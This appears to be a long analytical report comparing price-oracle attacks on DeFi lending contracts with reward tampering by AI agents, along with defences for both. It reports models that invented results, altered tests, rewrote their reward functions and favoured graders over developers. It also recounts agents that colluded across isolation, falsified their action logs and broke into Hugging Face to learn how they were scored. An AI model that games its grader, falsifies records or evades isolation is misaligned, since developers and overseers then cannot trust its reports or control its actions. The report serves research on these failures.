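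Yan and colleagues also took over the tools that supplied prices and news. On one day the false feed showed Apple at $100 and Microsoft at $200, each down about 60%. The adaptive agent treated the low prices as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the feed showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it did nothing, because it wrongly counted the Apple shares as still in its portfolio. The first two decisions were reasonable responses to false prices, as a contract's would be, but a contract that reads its balances from the ledger would not have made the third-day mistake, which was the agent's own.

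### A test of credibility that the sender can pass

Wang and Saxena found that a false report's success depended on its wording. Removing either the mention of a source, such as federal investigators, or the signs of urgency, such as the word "breaking", from the story about the arrested chief executive cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the story still reported the arrest. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" to the stories reduced success by 60% to 80%.

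This result rests on very little data. Wang and Saxena tested each version of the story five times on a single stock, with the model set to give nearly the same answer each time. One of the phrases they count as a source mentions a trading halt, which is additional evidence and not just a sign of credibility.

By contrast, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that the named publisher made almost no difference to forecasting systems built on small open models. Fabricated articles that differed only in the named publisher raised the forecast probability by 21.5 percentage points when attributed to major news agencies and by 21.2 points when attributed to obscure websites. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives weight to sources that a forecaster ignores. Text length could also matter, since a full article has many more signs of being real news, apart from the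 publisher's name, than a 30-word post does.

If the wording result holds up, the two kinds of agent differ in how they can be deceived. A lending contract checks how a price arrives, for instance whether it carries a valid signature, and then accepts any number. The trading agent had no means of checking how the news arrived, and its response depended on how the news was written. A forger has to steal a key or find a flaw to get a false price past the contract's check, but can get a false story past the agent by choosing the right words. Hand-written checks can be just as weak. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a browser assistant that waited for the user to click before it ran certain tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another program in the browser could fake the click with six lines of code.

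Research on photographs may explain why a model would learn such a poor test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label very well in ordinary pictures but that a small change can destroy. A named source may be a pattern of this kind, although the paper covers only images. Genuine breaking news usually names its source, so a named source is useful evidence for a model that learns from real news, but it stops being reliable when somebody deliberately imitates the pattern.

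Asking a model directly whether a story is false does not solve the problem. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one article at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if one article in a hundred were fabricated, about 98% of the flagged articles would be genuine. The models did much better at comparing articles, picking out the fabricated one 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated. In real use, nobody can give them that information. When the models explained their forecasts, their written reasons included doubts about the fabricated event in only about 5% of cases.

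An agent that can compare its inputs still has an advantage over a lending contract. Moonwell's contract had nothing to compare with its price of $1.12, while GPT-4o received both real and fake indicators and disregarded the fake ones. The advantage disappears when an attacker controls all the inputs. The agent that bought Apple after a 60% fall in one day could have checked the price against the news, but Yan and colleagues had changed the news to match.

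## Reward tampering: when the agent distorts its own signal

The trading agents in the last experiments read prices and news that somebody else had falsified. An AI agent can also falsify a signal itself if it gains by doing so. During training and in most tests, a grader scores the agent's work. The grader may be a program that runs a few checks, a reward model, or another language model that reads the work. It cannot observe directly whether the agent did what its developers wanted, so it relies on signs such as a passed check. In reward tampering, the agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes it or the data that process receives.

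### The agent in the trader's place

In reward tampering, the AI agent is more like the trader who attacks a lending contract than like the contract itself, even though the agent and the contract are both automated. The grader is like the contract because it gives rewards automatically, based on a signal it cannot verify.

| | Oracle attack | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Who distorts the signal | The trader | The AI agent |
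| What acts on the signal | The lending contract | The grader |
| Payment | A loan | Reward |
| Target quantity | What the collateral would sell for | How well the agent did the intended task |
| Who loses | Depositors | The people who wanted the task done |

None of the research in this section concerns blockchains, so the correspondence is an inference from the definitions.

The same model can be in the position of either the contract or the attacker. When it reads the news and trades, it relies on signals others can distort, as the contract does, and greater ability can protect it. GPT-4o, for example, disregarded fake indicators that had fooled a smaller model. But when a grader is scoring the model, greater ability makes it more capable of distorting the score.

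Eisenberg's gain also differs from an agent's reward. He could spend the money he borrowed from Mango Markets, and presumably wanted money long before he found the platform. An agent's reward is only a number, but training reinforces whatever behavior produced it, so successful tampering teaches the agent to tamper again. Whether the agent also comes to want the number is a separate question and harder to answer.

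### Changing the rule or changing the input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward, and an agent can tamper with either the function or the function's input.

Tampering with the reward function includes rewriting its code and interfering with the feedback people use to correct it. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use this bug to set its own score.

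An agent can tamper with the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. A hypothetical self-driving car, for example, finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

Rewriting the reward function changes the grader's acting rule. None of the oracle attackers described earlier did the equivalent, which would have been to change the lending terms. They supplied a false price, which corresponds to tampering with the input. A forged signal, such as the car's false GPS position, is also input tampering, and so, less obviously, is manipulation. Suppose an agent puts a picture of a finished job in front of the grader's camera. The camera accurately shows what is in front of it, just as Mango's oracle accurately reported the prices on three exchanges. Everitt and colleagues still call this tampering, because the picture breaks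 the image's normal relationship to the facts that matter for the task.

An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering, by reaching a situation that the reward function overvalues. The borrower described earlier, who pledged 900,000 tokens at an accurate price, exploited a lender in the same way, without changing the lending rule or the price.

An agent can sometimes make an otherwise false answer true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that earns reward for accurate predictions of share prices. It predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets full reward.

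### Why maximizing reward can favor tampering

Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward.

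In the usual textbook diagram of training by rewards, an action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The diagram leaves out the reward function, treating it as a fixed rule. In practice, the reward function is a program on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the function to the diagram, which creates a second path from action to reward, in which the action changes the function and the function changes the reward. For input tampering, they add the way observations depend on the world, which creates another such path.

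People benefit only from what happens to the state of the world, but an agent that maximizes the reward it observes will use whichever path yields more of it. The diagram can prove that the agent has no reason to tamper if it contains no path through tampering. When such a path exists, whether the agent has a reason to use it depends on how much reward each path yields.

Suppose a robot has ten hours to carry diamonds to a goal area and can deliver one per hour. At the end of each hour, a camera counts the diamonds there, and the reward is the count times a multiplier of 1. If the robot delivers diamonds for all ten hours, it earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

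Suppose the robot could spend the first three hours breaking into the computer that stores the multiplier and raising it to 10. It would then deliver seven diamonds in the remaining seven hours and earn 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 280. Or it could spend the first three hours attaching a picture of 100 diamonds over the lens, and then earn 100 per hour for seven hours without delivering anything.

| Plan | Diamonds delivered | Observed reward | Reward under the original function | Original function applied to the robot's beliefs |
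|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for ten hours | 10 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Raise the multiplier, then work | 7 | 280 | 28 | 28 |
| Cover the lens with a picture | 0 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The robot loses three hours of work whatever multiplier it chooses, just as forging a large price costs no more than forging a small one. Any multiplier above about 1.96 makes the break-in worthwhile. This kind of tampering is more attractive on longer tasks because the three lost hours matter less. If the task lasted 100 hours, any multiplier above about 1.06 would be enough.

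A robot that navigates with the same camera its grader uses has some reason not to cover the lens, because it would no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the grader has a separate camera. A trader attacking a price oracle is like the robot with a separately filmed grader, since a false price on one exchange does not stop the trader from seeing the true price elsewhere.

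### Changing what the agent maximizes

Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers that keep it away from the grader, so they look for objectives that give the agent no reason to tamper. The last two columns of the table show how two of these objectives work.

The first is to have the agent predict the results of each plan and score them with its current reward function. A multiplier that the robot might install later then doesn't affect the scores. Breaking into the computer scores 28 and honest work scores 55, so the robot chooses honest work.

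This does not help against the picture, because the original function would also count 100 diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss an older proposal for that problem, which applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's image. The robot knows that it covered the lens and delivered nothing, so the plan scores zero. The method works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the function misreads.

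Scoring plans with the current reward function raises another problem when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which the function initially rewards collecting rocks, although the user wants diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The result depends on the agent's objective:

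- An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function, but plans as if that function will always guide it, does not avoid the user. It gets the correction and collects diamonds.

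The last agent is easy to correct because it ignores a fact about its future. The agent that protects its function would be better if that function were right and accidents were the main danger.

Alternatively, the agent can treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants. It then visits the user early to learn. But it also has a reason to seek more information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention. The designer must also specify how corrections relate to the user's wishes, and a mistake in that specification could make the agent dismiss a valid correction.

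All these results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if, for example, an agent could persuade others to cooperate by showing them that it had changed its reward function. The objectives also don't improve a badly chosen reward function. The reason to tamper arises for an agent that maximizes observed reward, and training does not necessarily produce such an agent.

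### What language models have done

"Reward hacking" often covers three different things. An agent can exploit a flawed test by getting a good score without doing the task or changing the test. It can alter the test by changing the scoring program or the inputs or records that program reads. It can also want reward for its own sake, with a high score as its final goal. Records of an agent's actions can show that it exploited or altered a test, but they rarely reveal its final goal. For example, a student might exploit a test by copying from an answer key left on the desk, or alter it by changing the grade book, and in either case might want the grade only to please a parent.

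Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration of models altering their own reward signal in 2024. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened less than 1% of the time, but that neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

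Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on whether each measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They urged caution about Denison's study on all three counts, mainly because its unusual training might not resemble anything done in practice. They judged reward hacking as a whole "weakly plausible", a term they use for the quality and direction of the evidence, not for a probability. They published in October 2026 but searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their verdict doesn't account for the later evidence below.

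#### Shortcuts in ordinary work

The training in Denison's experiment led models toward gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead gave 13 models tasks that they could do either honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All of these models are well behind current ones.

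Most of the exploits took advantage of a flawed test. In one run, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. In other runs, models altered the test. One model reasoned that changing the number of iterations in a speed test would improve the reported result without making the code faster. This kind of tampering was one of the two main types of exploit for four of the models, including the two with the highest exploit rates.

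Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. The median number of steps in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and exploits became more common in all 13 models. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks had a few on the hard ones, but increases that small could be due to chance.

Training with rewards also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as the same model. V3 then learned mainly from examples and had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero learned from rewards and had a rate of 13.9%. Rewards may not be the only cause, because all of the later training differed between the two models.

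Where Thaman could read the models' reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. A model aiming only to finish its task could reason the same way, so the benchmark does not show that any model pursued reward for its own sake.

#### Whether models follow the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to win the grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders to tell the two apart.

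Researchers made two copies of one model and trained the first on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about what graders and leadership want must be influencing them, and which copy breaks the promise more often shows whose preference they follow.

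Højmark and colleagues used this indirect method for two reasons. A model may suspect a test if its instructions mention a grader's preference. It may also assume that users share the preference if it learns only what graders like, so the documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's.

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed graders reward finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

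Learning to exploit tests had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. Beliefs about the grader shifted the model's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, and those of a version trained in reward hacking by 86 points.

This is evidence that training with rewards can make a model follow its grader against its developers. It does not show that the late version of o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A model might also please graders to avoid modification or gain influence later, and Højmark and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these motives with their measure. The experiment also covers unreleased versions of an old model, so it does not show how much safety training would have reduced the effect.

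#### Agents that tried to find out how they were scored

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and reported what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Each agent in the test had to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how the test generated its strings. They could then produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything.

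That exploited a flaw in the test, and Wijk and colleagues believe it would have earned a passing score. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the agents spent the following days trying to get past it.

The agents tried to alter the test by replacing the target software with easier versions, falsifying the records of their own actions and interfering with the scoring. About 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had falsified the output of some commands, apparently only in small trials. None found a general way to fool the scorer during the investigation period, which ended on July 13.

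The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this work. They were looking for records of other runs of the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Someone planning an oracle attack can often read the lender's code, but these agents broke into another company's systems to look for equivalent information about the scorer.

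The agents clearly wanted passing scores, but some deliberately ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do that unless it had already given up on passing. Some had given up because they had seen the secret string and expected the scorer to disqualify them, and other agents used this to recruit them. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether any agent wanted reward for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records. The agreed scope left out how the behavior arose in training.

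#### One rate for several kinds of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates for 20 much newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

According to Faisal, an agent cheats in this test if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a boundary. The agent that freed up space by deleting another team's file exploited a flawed test rather than tampering with it, because it didn't change how free space was measured. An agent that changed the measurement would have tampered with the test, but would count the same in the published rate. The rates measure how often agents cheat, but not how often they tamper or why.

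Gray Swan's figures are also hard to compare with those of other organizations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A model that found a flaw in the scoring but stayed within the scope and rules could count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under the institute's.

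## Defences and what each one assumes

Lending contracts and graders both act on a signal they cannot verify, and their designers have arrived at similar defences. These defences make a false signal harder to produce or less damaging, but they do not let the contract or the grader measure the target quantity directly. Each defence also depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate.

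### Several sources and a median

Suppose five reporters give a token's price as $98, $99, $100, $101 and $102. The mean and the median (the middle number) are both $100. If an attacker takes over the two lowest reporters and has each send $10,000, the mean jumps to about $4,061, but the median only moves to $102. As long as three of the five reporters are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. An attacker who controls three can set the median. Nostra's oracle blended only two sources, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean.

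Using the median of several price reports as a defence assumes that the reports go wrong independently. If five reporters all read the same exchange pool, one trade there changes all five numbers, and the median is no more accurate than the mean. The lender Polter Finance lost $12 million in November 2024 because its sources were too closely related. According to Three Sigma's *DeFi Attack Vectors (2024 Jan-Nov)*, Polter priced a token from two pools belonging to one exchange, and the attacker drained both.

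Taking prices from several exchanges helps only if the attacker can't afford to trade on all of them. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three exchanges that Mango's oracle averaged, where the price peaked at $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91. The median of those peaks is still eleven times the starting price. *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi*, by the oracle company Chainlink, advertises feeds that combine several data providers across hundreds of exchanges. That gives bitcoin real protection, but a token that trades on three exchanges has only three prices to combine, however many providers relay them.

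Reporters who look separate may collude or be one person using several names. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, gives the example of Orisi, an early Bitcoin oracle with several anonymous reporters.

For learned systems, the counterpart is an ensemble of reward models, which each score an answer so that training can use a combined score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested this with models that are now very old. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members were trained separately from the start than when they differed only in the last stage. Some reward hacking remained because sometimes every member made the same mistake. Shared training data can weaken an ensemble in the same way that a shared exchange pool weakens a median of price feeds.

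Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained largely through rewards, describes a stricter rule. To decide whether a coding task was fit for training, Reflection AI asked a model three times about each of several criteria and discarded the task if any valid answer was negative. If each check missed 10% of bad tasks, three independent checks would all miss only 0.1%, but three checks that made the same mistakes would still miss 10%. The rule also discards good tasks. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of them, three independent checks would reject 27%. A developer can replace a discarded task, but a lender that acted only when all three price reporters agreed would stop working whenever one failed.

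### Averaging over time

Many attackers have needed little money of their own because they used flash loans. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

In the pool example, the attacker lost $320,000 when other traders pushed the price back down from $25. With a flash loan, the attacker can do everything in one transaction: borrow the $400,000 needed to move the price, take the $1.5 million from the lender, sell the tokens back to the pool for $400,000 and repay the loan. Nobody else can trade during the transaction, so the attacker avoids the loss in the pool and the profit rises to $1.4 million before fees.

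A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted, so a price that an attacker distorts and restores within one transaction doesn't affect the average. To move the average, the attacker must use money that can stay in the pool until at least the next block.

Suppose the lender uses a 30-minute average and other traders correct the pool after 12 seconds. The false price counts for 1/150 of the average, so pushing the pool to $25 raises the average to only $1.16, too little to make the loan worth more than the collateral. To break even with the same 100,000 tokens, the attacker would have to multiply the pool's price by about 62,000, which takes nearly $25 million up front, compared with about $35,000 without averaging.

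These figures assume that other traders correct the price. If nobody sells, the attacker can leave the pool at $25 for half an hour at no further cost, and the average also rises to $25. The tokens with the fewest attentive traders are also those whose prices are cheapest to manipulate.

An average also lags behind a real price change. Suppose a token suddenly falls from $100 to $60 and stays there, and a lender advances 75% of the reported value. The table compares a 30-minute mean with a 30-minute median, the price that the token traded above for half of the window.

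| Minutes after the fall | Mean | Loan per token | Median | Loan per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $93.33 | $70 | $100 | $75 |
| 10 | $86.67 | $65 | $100 | $75 |
| 20 | $73.33 | $55 | $60 | $45 |
| 30 | $60 | $45 | $60 | $45 |

For the first fifteen minutes, anyone can buy a token for $60 and borrow more than that against it, without manipulating anything. The median is harder to manipulate, because an attacker has to sustain the distortion for half the window, but it also takes that long to reflect a real price change.

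Ormer, the oracle proposed by Bai and colleagues, uses a median over time and combines estimates from windows of different lengths to shorten this delay. On about 4.1 million past exchange prices, its average error was 15.3% smaller and its delay 49.3% shorter than those of a time-weighted mean. Its resistance to manipulation depends on the assumption that an attacker can distort only a limited number of the prices in each window. Bai and colleagues say they need this assumption because, if every price in the window is false, a contract with no other information may have no way to work out the true one.

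A trading agent that waits for a second source before acting on a headline, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, makes the same trade-off, because it also reacts late to true news.

### Limits on how far a price may move

A contract can refuse any price that differs too much from the previous one. Suppose it lets the price rise by at most 10% an hour. An attacker who borrows 60% of the collateral's quoted value profits from abandoning the loan only once the quoted price exceeds 1.67 times the true price. Reaching that level would take six hourly steps, and the attacker would have to keep the market distorted throughout. The false prices at Mango, Nostra, Bonzo and Moonwell were all wrong by a factor of more than ten, so a limit like this would have caught them. It would have missed the 2.85% error from Aave's misfiring cap.

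A limit on each step does not limit the total over many steps. Harvest Finance had a check that was supposed to stop deviations above 3%, but Sigma Prime reports that an attacker still took $24 million from it in 2020 by repeating a flash-loan attack. For example, a 1% gain on $50 million of borrowed money would be $500,000, and 48 rounds would yield $24 million.

The contract also needs a rule for what to do when a price breaks the limit, and every available rule is wrong in some cases. Substituting the highest allowed price, as Aave does, produces a false price if the limit is badly set. Moving toward the new price in steps is too slow in a real crash. At 10% an hour, the contract takes seven hours to catch up with a token that has lost half its value, and loans that should be liquidated stay open in the meantime. Halting altogether also leaves those loans open.

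Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, combined time averaging, secure hardware at the data source, faster networking and a circuit breaker that adapts to the market. In their simulations, the combination reduced the price error from an attack from 55.56% to less than 5%. An error of 5% is too small to make defaulting on an ordinary loan profitable, but it could still trigger liquidations among borrowers with margins as thin as those at Aave.

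Maier and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, a firm limit on how far developers optimize an AI system. A lender can calculate how far the collateral's price must be inflated before a borrower profits by abandoning the loan, but developers training on human preferences have to guess where to set their limit.

### Keeping the signal out of reach

Forging a signal requires access to the channel that carries it, so designers try to deny access to anyone who would gain from a false report. This defence fails if an attacker can bypass the access controls, as happened at Bonzo and Ostium, and at KiloEx, a derivatives exchange that lost about $7.5 million in April 2025. Hacken notes that people often describe the KiloEx attack as oracle manipulation, although the attacker got in through a flaw in the chain of contracts that controlled who could set prices. Even perfect access controls don't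 prevent manipulation, because anyone can trade in the market that the oracle reads.

Graders can use this defence more fully, because they can hide what they will measure. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Agents could work with examples, practice data or tests. Only the submitted files then went to a separate offline verifier, which used its own clean copy of the checking code to score the work on cases the agent had never seen.

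Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 trials. Language models screened every trial record for agents that had pursued the score without doing the intended work, and people checked each finding before counting it. This review found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% (11 of its 208 trials).

Tampering with the grader never raised a score. One model, Inkling, edited the program that collected its changes to hide the forbidden ones, but the verifier used its own copy of the files. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to guess the secret numbers used to generate the hidden cases. Other agents exploited the task itself, for instance by submitting stored copies of the example parts in a design task, and gained little. Eight of the 38 attempts earned some reward, which Cole and colleagues reset to zero. This lowered each model's average by at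 most 0.13 points out of 100.

This is good evidence for separating the agent from the grader, although it comes from few attempts, only some of which targeted the grader. The graders were also unusually strong. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. Cole and colleagues kept 26 of the about 400 tasks that passed the automated checks. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were supposed to be isolated from one another.

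A barrier matters even more during training, where a successful hack teaches the model to hack again. For command-line tasks, Reflection AI at first ran the verifier in the same environment as the agent. It found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and moved the verifier out of that environment. It also gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known hacks and removed every task on which that agent earned full marks with a bad solution. Tasks with hacks that the adversarial agent failed to find would still remain.

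Hiding the test cases protects against agents that fit their work to the cases they can see, whether or not they intend to cheat. Cole and colleagues could compare scores on provided and hidden cases for 21 tasks, and submissions scored 18 points higher on the provided ones. Argon's gap was 35 points, and grading on the provided cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. In software engineering, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

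But secrecy also deprives honest agents of useful information. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their hidden scores, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The agents at OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to overcome secrecy about scoring. In any case, a lending contract on a public ledger can't use secrecy.

### Limits on the action itself

A cap on borrowing limits the damage when the signal is wrong. In the pool example, suppose the lender advances at most $60,000 in total against the token, whatever its reported price. The attacker now loses money however far they push the price and however many tokens they pledge. Near their best option, they multiply the price by 2.3 and borrow $60,000 against tokens worth about $43,500. They gain $16,500 on the loan but lose $17,600 in the pool. The cap fixes the amount available to the attacker. Raising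 the cut-off worked in the bank's credit score example because the amount available was fixed there too.

An attacker with a flash loan loses nothing in the pool, so against such an attacker the cap limits the theft but doesn't prevent it. Somebody also has to set the cap according to the market's depth and lower it when the market gets thinner. Once the cap is full, the lender turns away honest borrowers too.

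The cap must also limit a quantity that the false signal does not shrink. When Moonwell's oracle valued cbETH at $1.12, a cap of $60,000 at reported prices would have let users borrow more than 53,000 cbETH, actually worth about $118 million. A cap on the number of tokens would have stayed the same whatever price the oracle reported.

Wang and Saxena's freeze and loss limit for trading agents operate outside the language model and prevented both kinds of crash in simulation. Such a limit needs its own accurate record of what the agent holds. The agent that lost 61% in Yan and colleagues' test kept selling shares because its account still listed them. A loss limit computed from that account would probably have missed the growing bet, but one computed from the broker's record of completed trades should have caught it.

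Graders can also cap scores. A score in OWE-Bench cannot exceed 100%, however fast or efficient a solution appears to be. A single false result among a model's eight attempts can therefore raise its average for that task by at most 12.5 points, and its overall average by less than half a point. A contract that lends in proportion to an asset's price has no such cap, even if someone forges a price of a trillion dollars.

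### Delay and human review

A lender could wait an hour after each request, check the price again, and lend only if the collateral was still sufficient. An attacker would then have to sustain the false price for an hour, giving other traders time to sell and the operators time to notice. Honest borrowers would also have to wait an hour for every loan. The same delay would be dangerous for liquidations, since collateral can lose much of its value in an hour.

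A mandatory delay before changes to a contract's settings take effect works as a defence only if someone checks the changes during that time. At Moonwell, voters approved a faulty price formula, and the same waiting period then delayed the fix.

Letting cautious changes through at once and making risky ones wait works for cutting a borrowing limit, but not for correcting a price. Moonwell's risk manager could cut the borrowing limit immediately under such an arrangement. Repairing the price of cbETH, however, meant multiplying it by about 2,000, which is also what an attacker would want to do. The contract cannot distinguish the two, so someone has to have the power to decide quickly, and that person can make a mistake or lose the key.

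People reviewing AI agents also run short of time. Claude Fable 5.2 processed and produced an average of 211 million tokens, or fragments of text, per OWE-Bench trial, far more than a person could read. If language models do the reading and people check only what the models flag, those people can correct false accusations but are unlikely to see exploits the models missed.

### A learned model that vets the price

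A fixed limit can't distinguish a manipulated price from a real crash, but a learned model might if it also uses trading volumes, related tokens and the news. Caldarelli reviews several proposals. Supra, the company whose verifier failed at Bonzo, has proposed using AI agents to report prices. The agents would put up a deposit and face penalties for poor performance. SenteTruth, a research design, queries several language models and checks that their answers agree. It also makes each model answer consistently, because a blockchain's nodes must all reach the same result. AiRacleX uses language models to search a lender's code for known weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

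Caldarelli concludes from published research and existing products that AI can serve as an additional filter but cannot remove the need to trust unverifiable inputs. Even a very capable model gets its information from the same outside world that the contract cannot check. Using a model also adds risks, such as invented facts, inconsistent answers and vulnerability to deliberate deception. More intelligent reporters would have made no difference in the Bonzo attack, because the attacker sent the forged price straight to the verifier.

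A filter could still be worth having, depending on how often it raises false alarms. Caldarelli points out that outliers are not necessarily wrong. If the price updates every minute, a model that catches 95% of manipulated prices and blocks only 1% of correct ones would still raise about 14 false alarms a day. These would probably cluster in turbulent hours, when liquidations matter most.

Developers already use models to check other models' work, with some caution. Reflection AI had a model examine coding solutions that had passed their tests, and gave no reward to those it judged to be hacks. Cole and colleagues used language models only to look for exploits, not to award scores, partly because text inserted into a submission can sway a model. In both projects, the reviewing model could take credit away but not grant it, so an agent that fooled it would do no more harm than if there were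 no reviewer. Lenders cannot copy this so easily, because blocking a correct price can also cause losses.

### Whether the defences worked or attackers moved on

*Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Hall and Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. They divided these into attacks on price feeds and attacks on flaws in a program's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

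The share of losses from false prices fell from 72% to 45%. This alone doesn't show that oracle defences worked. If total losses had doubled between the two periods, losses from false prices would have risen by a quarter. The shares also depend heavily on a few cases, since two attacks, of $197 million and $181 million, make up 31% of the total.

Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, which covers 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025, groups flash-loan price manipulation with reentrancy, an attack that calls a program again before it has finished updating its records. Losses in this category fell from roughly $500 million in 2022 (about 19% of the $2.62 billion total) to less than $7 million in 2025 (under 1% of $680 million). Total losses fell by about three-quarters, so attackers did not make up the difference elsewhere in decentralised finance. Logic flaws caused 89% of the losses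 that remained.

Immunefi credits time-averaged prices, Chainlink's feeds and better protection against reentrancy. It sells security services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and it infers the cause from the timing. Comparing lenders with and without these defences in the same year would be stronger evidence. The explanation is still plausible, because time-averaged prices defeat flash-loan manipulation.

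Immunefi does find displacement in a different kind of attack, the theft of private keys. Its share of losses from blockchain programs fell, but companies that hold customers' tokens lost over $1.6 billion in 2025 through failures of this kind, including $1.5 billion at the exchange Bybit.

Attackers have other ways to distort prices, and a time average would not reliably have stopped any of the attacks described here. The 2026 attacks on Tectonic, Ostium, Bonzo and Nostra took about $157 million before recoveries, more than twenty times Immunefi's 2025 figure for the whole category. Reports on these attacks describe thin markets, compromised systems and a faulty verifier. Immunefi also reports a $285 million loss at Drift, a Solana platform, where the attackers spent six months deceiving people and combined a governance takeover with oracle abuse.

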